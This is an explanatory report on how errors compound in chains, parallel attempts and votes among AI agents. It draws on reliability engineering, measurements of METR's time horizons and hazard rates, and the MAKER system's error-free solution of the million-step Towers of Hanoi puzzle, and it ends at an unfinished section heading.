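# Reliability and compounding errors in teams of AI agents

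## How the chances of success combine in chains, parallel attempts and votes

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It uses a tool, for example to run code or open a web page, then reads the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes the task or gives up. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that work on the same task and pass on or combine their outputs. For example, one agent might write a program and another review it. Larger systems often have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

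People split a goal among agents mostly for practical reasons. A large job may not fit in the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once. Agents can save time by working on independent parts in parallel, and one agent can check another's work. But none of this guarantees a more reliable result, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) points out that researchers have often assumed that bigger teams do better.

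Whether it does depends first of all on how the team combines its members' work. Fortuna and Bertalanič borrow a classification from Ivan Steiner, who wrote about human groups in 1972. In what Steiner called a conjunctive task, every part has to succeed and one failure sinks the whole. A disjunctive task needs only one member to find the answer, provided the group recognises it. When nobody can recognise the right answer on sight, a team can fall back on a vote. Each arrangement has its own formula, and the formulas give very different results for the same agents. (Where a figure below has no named source, it comes from direct calculation with these formulas.)

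### Every step must succeed

Suppose a job has n steps and fails if any step is wrong. Let the step success rate, p, be the probability that an agent does a step correctly, given that all earlier steps were correct. The first step succeeds in a fraction p of runs, and the second succeeds in a fraction p of those, so both succeed in a fraction p × p of all runs. By the product rule, all n steps succeed in a fraction p^n of runs, which is the job's end-to-end reliability.

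An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would need a step success rate of about 99.5%, or one error in 200 steps instead of one in 20. If p is the step success rate, the chance of completing a job correctly falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is roughly 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows a chain about ten times as long.

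Engineers call the rule Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to his analysis of early failures of the V-1 missile, although other accounts place his formal work on it in the United States after the war. By 1952 the rule was in use in the United States, where Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would function 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components 5% of the time. He also calculated that if only one missile in twenty may fail, each of 50 components has to be 99.9% reliable.

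An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies the same law to agents. With 98% accuracy per agent, a pipeline of five is right 90.4% of the time and a pipeline of ten 81.7%. Raising the accuracy of all ten agents to 99% would bring the longer pipeline to 90.4% as well, so halving each agent's error rate helps about as much as removing half the agents. The formula therefore does not support the article's conclusion that improving individual agents does very little for the whole once errors can spread unchecked.

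### One success is enough

When several agents attempt the same task and only one needs to succeed, the group fails only if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, five attempts that each have a 30% chance of success have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

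Redundancy means having several agents do the same step, so that the step can still succeed if one of them fails. Carhart recommended redundancy for missiles because it doesn't require better parts. His example was a guidance system that works 75% of the time. If a second such system takes over when the first fails, the missile is lost only if both fail, and reliability rises to 94%. He added that the device that switches between them must also be reliable.

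For agents, the corresponding device is a verifier, which is any check that accepts or rejects a result, such as a test suite, another model or a person. The 83% above assumes a perfect verifier. If the team can't tell which of its five answers are correct and picks one at random, its chance of success is 30%, the same as with a single attempt. The at-least-one formula therefore gives the upper limit on the team's success rate, and how close the team gets to it depends on the verifier.

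### The majority decides

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p^3, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p^2(1 − p). At p = 0.9 these probabilities are 0.729 and 0.243, so the vote is right 97.2% of the time. At p = 0.4 they are 0.064 and 0.288, so the vote is right 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent.

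Whether adding voters helps depends on whether p, each voter's probability of being right, is above or below one half. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement, which requires that the voters be independent and share the same p, above one half. The majority's chance of being right then increases with every odd-numbered enlargement of the group and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and more tosses make it more likely that most land on that side. If p is below one half, the coin is weighted towards the wrong answer, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

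When each voter is right only slightly more than half the time, adding voters improves the group's accuracy slowly. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and 68.3% in a group of five.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer wins, and it may need much less than half the votes. If the wrong answers scatter over many values while the right ones agree, as can happen with a calculation, the right answer can win even when p is under one half. Fortuna and Bertalanič also warn that when a model keeps arriving at one particular wrong answer, more votes only reinforce it.

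### One job, five arrangements

The formulas can be nested. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and the computing budget is large enough to do everything three times. The calculations below assume that errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Steps attempted | Calculation | Chance the job ends correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | 20 | 0.9^20 | 12% |
| Three full runs, at least two must be right | 60 | majority formula at p = 0.12 | 4% |
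| Three full runs, a perfect verifier picks a right one if there is one | 60 | 1 − (1 − 0.12)^3 | 32% |
| A vote of three at every step | 60 | 0.972^20 | 57% |
| Three attempts at every step, a perfect verifier picks | 60 | 0.999^20 | 98% |

Four of the rows use the same number of attempts, but their results range from 4% to 98%. Voting on finished runs is worse than not voting, because a complete run is right only 12% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. Voting at each step can correct errors while each voter is still right 90% of the time. However, many jobs can't be divided neatly into steps whose answers can be compared, and all three agents have to start each step from the same correct state.

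The last row requires a verifier that makes no errors at any of the 20 steps, so it is an upper limit on what three attempts can do.

### What the formulas take for granted

All of these sums assume that every error is fatal. In practice an agent may notice a mistake three steps later and go back. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the effective step success rate becomes p + (1 − p)r. At p = 0.9 and r = one half this is 0.95, and the 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time instead of 12%. (The O'Reilly article uses this same formula for automatic checks between agents, with the share of errors caught in place of r, which amounts to assuming that every caught error also gets repaired.)

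These calculations also assume that every step has the same success rate. The product rule still holds when the rates differ, but raising their average to the power of the number of steps always overstates the chance of success. Suppose 19 steps never fail and the twentieth fails half the time. The average success rate is 0.975, and 0.975^20 is about 60%, but the true chance of success is 50%. Unequal rates also affect where voting is useful, since voting on the 19 steps that never fail would not improve the result.

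The success rate per step, p, has to be measured. Over a hundred steps, 99% per step gives a 37% chance of success and 98% gives 13%, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the answer almost threefold. The rate is also not a fixed property of a model. Carhart defined reliability as the probability of performing a required function under operational conditions for a specified time, and he stressed that narrower limits or a longer time would lower it. In his history of the V-2 rocket, he put its reliability in German wartime use at 75 or 80%, but when captured V-2s were fired at White Sands after the war, 32 of 68 succeeded, or 47%. A model's success rate on one benchmark, with one set of tools and instructions, may change as much under other conditions.

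### Correlation helps chains and hurts backups

Independence is the assumption that causes the most confusion, because its failure does not push all the results the same way.

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If they always fail together, perhaps because both rest on the same misreading of the instructions, both succeed 90% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make a chain more likely to succeed, because the failures fall in the same runs and leave more runs without errors.

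Correlation between failures lowers reliability when two agents attempt the same step as backups for each other. If each agent succeeds 90% of the time and they fail independently, there is a 1% chance that both fail, so at least one succeeds 99% of the time. If they always fail together, the second agent adds nothing and the figure drops to 90%.

Error correlation, written ρ, ranges from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If two agents or steps are each right with probability p, the probability that both are right, as a chain requires, is p^2 + ρp(1 − p). The probability that at least one is right, which is enough when one backs up the other, is 1 − (1 − p)^2 − ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.81 + 0.09ρ and 0.99 − 0.09ρ. Correlation raises a chain's chance of success by the same amount that it lowers the chance of success with a backup.

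The two directions hold for any number of parts. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) proved that "associated" parts all work together at least as often as the product of their success rates, and all fail together at least as often as the product of their failure rates. Association is a strong form of positive dependence, in which any two quantities that never fall as the parts do better have a covariance of zero or more. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, apply this to systems of associated parts. A chain is at least as reliable as the product rule gives, and a set of backups is at most as reliable as the at-least-one formula gives.

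The step success rate defined above is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded, so multiplying these rates gives a chain's exact chance of success, whether or not the steps are independent. The result can be wrong if someone instead tests each step on its own, across easy and hard jobs alike, and multiplies those rates.

Differences in difficulty between jobs often make failures correlated, even when agents don't influence each other. If an agent gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth, its average step success rate is 90%. The product rule gives it a 12% chance of completing a 20-step job, but the actual chance is 90%. A majority vote among three copies at each step would raise the step success rate to 97.2% if the copies failed independently. Here it stays at 90%, because all three copies fail on the same jobs.

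Real models show a milder version of this. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran thirteen small models on school mathematics problems and told them to answer before reasoning, which lowered the scores. A single try was right 34.3% of the time on average. At that rate, at least one of thirty independent tries would almost certainly be right, but at least one was right on only 54.4% of the problems. Voting helped even less, as going from two voters to thirty added only 0.3 percentage points. Fortuna and Bertalanič express the loss as an effective team size, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent agents that would steady an average as much as N correlated ones do. At ρ = 0.5, five agents count as 1.7, thirty count as 1.9, and no team counts as more than two, however large it is.

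Agents that never exchange a message can still make correlated errors, because they may share training data, instructions or a misleading document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops human voters from influencing each other, but their votes are still correlated because they have the same evidence, concepts and distractions. The study of fifteen models on legal questions measures how strongly the errors of different models coincide.

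Correlation between votes quickly lowers the 57% chance of success in the running example. If the three votes at each step are independent half the time and copies of each other the other half, a step succeeds 93.6% of the time and the whole job 27%. If they are always copies, the job's chance of success falls back to 12%, despite using three times the compute.

In the cases that follow, long tasks done by one agent test whether every step has the same chance of success. The million-step puzzle tests whether a very long chain can succeed with a known p and a vote at each step, and the legal questions test whether voters are independent. The false claim passed along a chain and the test-checked code port bear on whether every error is fatal. The comparison of team structures and the shared game test whether p stays the same once agents have to divide the work. The search for software vulnerabilities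 tests whether parallel attempts are independent enough for the at-least-one formula.

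## One agent on longer and longer tasks

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the product rule to language models token by token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of being wrong and nothing can undo an error, an answer of T tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^T. LeCun still held in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", as the news site PPC Land reported from a seminar at New York University. (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

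Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument that errors compound exponentially assumes the same risk for every token, independent errors and no recovery. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption. Using other people's measurements, they estimate that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they treat the rest as almost free of error. If all 1,000 tokens of an answer carry a 1% risk of error, the answer is almost never right, but if only 90 of them do, it is right about 40% of the time (own arithmetic).

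That is still exponential decay, but slower. The decay would be gentler than exponential only if the number of decisive tokens grew more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they also describe the share of such tokens as stable, which would make the decay exponential again. They call their paper a synthesis and fit no curves.

Tokens are a poor unit for measuring an agent's reliability because an agent can write a wrong line of code, run it, read the error message and fix the line. It is more useful to measure whether agents fail more often on longer tasks, and how much more often.

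### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors, takes eight hours.

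Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

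The 110 minutes are human working time, not a measure of how long o3 can keep going. An agent may need much more or less time for the same task. Human time is also a rough measure of the work in a task, because it depends on who does the task. On a set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

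Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. They also calculated an 80% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five. This horizon had doubled at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

### A half-life for agents

The gap between the two horizons is a test of the product rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. If task length is measured by the time a human would need, each further minute carries the same risk of a fatal error, however far the agent has already come. This is the product rule with very small steps. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, which is its 50% horizon.

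Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has about a 51% chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For o3, reliability would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person up to a minute and a half (own arithmetic).

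Ord compared his prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But a constant hazard makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues report that it is four to six times as long for every model. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted the same tasks and an unlucky selection would shift all the estimates in the same direction.

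People depart much further from the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that the human curve averages people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

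He read the agents' roughly exponential curve as a sign that they recover badly from errors. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined suggest that agents were getting better at this. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and its most common failure, in 16 runs, was giving up too early.

### Falling risk, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

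The Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last), has one more parameter. Under this model, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1.

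In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He put the typical k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout a task but much the same k. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also consistent with a k below 1, as an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a k between 0.82 and 0.63 (own arithmetic).

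Switching from a constant hazard to a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 changes the predictions most far from the 50% point. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 0.4% of eight-hour tasks and is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it completes 9% of the eight-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon shrinks to 3 seconds (own arithmetic). Hamilton's comparison doesn't firmly support either figure, because METR's own S-shaped curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, implies a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Ord called horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

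But a curve that flattens out doesn't prove that the risk falls during a task, because METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord noted this problem in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked it out in full in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026).

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, so that the agent gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.3. The hazard is constant within every single task. The average success rates nevertheless look like this (own arithmetic):

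| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Product rule applied to the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 13% |

In the average column, the agent fails 40% of its runs in the first hour and a quarter of the remaining runs in the second. The risk appears to fall because runs on hard tasks fail early, and almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones.

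Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Under his assumptions, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within the individual tasks, including values that mean a constant or rising hazard. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. In one of his simulations, the hazard was constant within every task, and the Weibull fit still gave a k of 0.53.

Running the same task twice does help show whether risk falls within a task or tasks only differ in difficulty. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 9% if it is hard, or 45% on average. This matches the success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If instead all one-hour tasks were equally hard and the risk fell within each, two runs would both succeed only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%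 of the time. In Zhao's model, two runs of length t both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t, so k within tasks can be worked out from the agreement between repeated runs.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, which cover 170 tasks in an older release and 228 in a newer one. He found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the older release, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. He compared runs launched at different times, since runs launched together may fail together because of a shared technical fault. In this comparison, only three of five leading models in the newer release showed a rising hazard. When he kept only tasks that people had timed and used all pairs of runs, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten models.

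The finding of a rising hazard is therefore fragile. It also requires the first hour of a long task to resemble a one-hour task. If long tasks pose harder problems per minute, the data would look the same. Zhao's negative result is on firmer ground, since the example above already shows that METR's curves alone cannot establish a falling hazard. (He discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.)

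### Following errors through a run

Experiments that score each step avoid some of this trouble. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, with a simulator that provided the right answers for scoring. In one task the model applied a series of edits to a short string. In another it followed a chain of links, opening each one to find the next. Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success across 10,664 runs: geometric decay (which the product rule implies), a sudden drop at some threshold, and a straight line. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

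On the chain of links, even the best of the three candidates often fit badly. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 87% of chains with 8 links. By the product rule it should have completed 76% of those with 16 links, but it completed 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where the rule gives 45%. These figures are noisy. All of Mittal's success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per rate, and two of the small models did better at 16 links than at 8. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old by 2026 standards.

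Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. This doesn't follow, because the hazard is the risk of a fatal error in a run that hasn't yet had one, while Mittal's average includes steps taken after the first error. Mittal observes that agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. Without recovery, the share of correct steps would fall even if the hazard were constant, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong.

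A second calculation in the paper mishandles an average. Mittal takes an average step success rate of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. By the product rule, that rate gives 2% success at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could give numbers like Mittal's, because the strong models would keep the average up on long tasks, as the easy tasks did in the example above.

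Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that measures the risk of error at each step more cleanly. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

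Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. So the success rate per turn did not stay constant, and a forecast based on the first turn would have been far too optimistic.

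To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history that the model sees. They replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. It fell further the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a string of mistakes may be another mistake. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but even they became less accurate when it contained errors.

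The two effects affect the product rule differently. If a single error ruins the job, self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of success, because it begins only after the first error. It matters when the agent could still repair the damage, because it makes the steps needed for the repair less reliable. The effect of length raises the risk of error even in a run that has had none, so it makes the hazard rise in the strict sense.

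When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Self-conditioning is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and most leading models now reason before they answer. Asking a model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list that they could add up correctly 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If every word carried the same risk, these would be error rates of about one in 10,000 and one in 1,900 (own arithmetic). Adding up a list is much simpler than an agent's usual work, although Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks.

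### What happens when several agents share a long task

Whether it helps to hand parts of a long task to fresh agents depends on how the hazard rate changes during the task. The following derivation is this report's own and uses the Weibull formula.

One agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−(t/s)^k). Now divide the task into n equal parts, give each to a new agent and assume that the hazard starts again from the beginning for each of them. Each agent completes its part with probability exp(−(t/(ns))^k). By the product rule, the exponent for all n parts together becomes n × (t/(ns))^k, which simplifies to n^(1−k) × (t/s)^k. The divided task therefore succeeds with probability

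exp(−n^(1−k) × (t/s)^k).

If k = 1, the factor n^(1−k) is 1 and dividing the task changes nothing. If the hazard falls, a single agent passes through its most dangerous stretch once, while each new agent has to pass through it again. If the hazard rises, each new agent takes over before the risk has grown. For a task that a single agent completes half the time, the formula gives:

| Number of agents | k = 0.7 (hazard falls) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 1.3 (hazard rises) |
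|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 71% |

The formula needs the k within a task, which Hamilton's fits don't provide. Their value of about 0.6 therefore doesn't show that four agents would reduce a 50% chance of success to 30%. In the example of easy and hard tasks, one agent completes 45% of the two-hour tasks. Two agents working an hour each also complete 45%, because they complete 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones. Someone who mistook the mixture for a falling hazard would expect two agents to complete only 36%, and would needlessly keep the work with one agent.

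Zhao's estimates would lead to the opposite advice. His median k for the leading models in METR's newer release is about 1.9. At that value, four agents would raise a 50% chance to over 80%. That figure is subject to all the doubts about his reading of METR's tasks, so it would be rash to design a team around it.

The formula also assumes that every handover succeeds. With k = 1.3, a team of four agents makes three handovers, and each must succeed more than 92% of the time or the team does worse than the single agent. The information the next agent needs depends on the task. In the running-total experiment it needs only one number, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning. Mittal shortened the history that models could see on tasks with more to keep track of, and their success then fell more steeply with task length. MAKER, the system that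 solved the million-step puzzle, divides the work as finely as possible, giving each step to a new agent.

### Why one test run says little about p

Even a hundred tests of a single step are too few to estimate p precisely enough to forecast a long job. If an agent passes 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 89% to 98%, so a job of 20 such steps would succeed somewhere between 9% and 65% of the time (own arithmetic).

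Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks in which an earlier review had found no errors. Where the models allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, but results still varied from run to run.

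Their measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that the agent completes in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents. These scores replace an earlier version whose formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency is still low and has improved much less than accuracy, and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks, each with one agent setup, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

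The scores also show that repeated attempts are not independent. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 80% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. If its runs were independent and all tasks were equally hard, two runs at the same task would both succeed 64% of the time. The consistency score implies that they both succeed about 75% of the time (own arithmetic). The agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks, so a second attempt fixes fewer of them than the at-least-one formula predicts.

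Even a well-measured p may hold for only one wording of the task. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning. With the rephrased instructions, the 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, according to the tracker.

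## A million-step puzzle solved without an error

MAKER gives each step of a task to several new agents and keeps the result that wins a vote among them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, each starting from the position the previous one left, and MAKER got them all right. The agents were copies of a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini.

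In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Researchers at Apple had already tried the puzzle on models that reason before they answer. As Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts, those models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. (Cognizant is the IT company whose AI lab built MAKER, in collaboration with the University of Texas at Austin.)

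### One move per agent

Each agent gets the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The agent replies with its move and the new position, which the next agent starts from.

An ordinary program collects the replies and counts two as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. It keeps asking new agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

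The program also throws out suspicious replies before they count as votes, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. In early trials they noticed that a confused agent tends to argue in circles at length or format its answer incorrectly. MAKER therefore discards any reply that is over 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The format check also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

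### The chance that a vote picks the right move

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree on the same answer, which is the worst case. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead and contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so this factor also gives the odds for the vote as a whole. The right answer wins with probability

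1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

In a task of s steps, all s votes have to pick the right answer. By the product rule, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The formula gives these results for the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves (own arithmetic). The right-hand column uses the error rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured for gpt-4.1-mini.

| Required lead k | 1 error in 1,000 votes | 2.2 errors in 1,000 votes |
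|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 99.998% |

The jump between k = 2 and k = 3 is large because each extra vote of lead divides the risk at every step by p/(1 − p), about 450 for gpt-4.1-mini. A puzzle 450 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of solving this puzzle, and a lead of four would do the same for a puzzle of about two billion moves (own arithmetic).

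Waiting for a lead also takes fewer votes than asking a fixed number of agents, because it adds votes only where agents disagree. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, a lead of three takes just over three votes per step on average. A majority vote among five agents would take five at every step and would complete the whole puzzle only 89% of the time (own arithmetic).

As in Condorcet's theorem, voting lowers accuracy if p is below one half. With p = 0.4, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and 2% of the time at k = 10.

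### Choosing a cheap model

Meyerson and colleagues first measured each model's error rate on a sample of single moves. They could do this easily because the strategy determines the right answer for every position. From the error rate they calculated the lead needed for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and from the lead and the price of the model they projected the cost:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
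|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | no lead is enough | – |

The model o3-mini had the lowest error rate but was not the best value. Gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it makes so many mistakes that the whole job would cost twelve times as much. The open model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest overall, but Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini because they found OpenAI's service more dependable over millions of calls.

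### Voting on longer stretches of work

MAKER could use fewer votes by having each agent return m moves at once and comparing whole batches. A batch is entirely right with probability p^m. The most likely wrong batch has one particular mistake, and its probability is (1 − p)p^(m−1). The ratio between the two is still p/(1 − p), so a lead of k is as reliable as before.

However, most long batches match neither of the two and are wasted. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost is proportional to 1/p^(m−1), so it grows exponentially with m. At 99% accuracy per move, the job is 2.7 times as expensive with batches of 100 moves as with single moves, and about 23,000 times as expensive with batches of 1,000 (own arithmetic). The formula underestimates the cost of long batches, because it assumes only one rival, while a longer batch can go wrong in more ways.

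Voting on whole runs, the extreme case, already did worse than no vote in the 20-step example. It would not work in practice for the Towers of Hanoi, because gpt-4.1-mini would produce the right sequence of moves in only about one run in 10^1,003 (own arithmetic). With enough complete runs, the right sequence would in principle win the vote, since it is still more likely than any particular wrong sequence.

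### How independent the votes were

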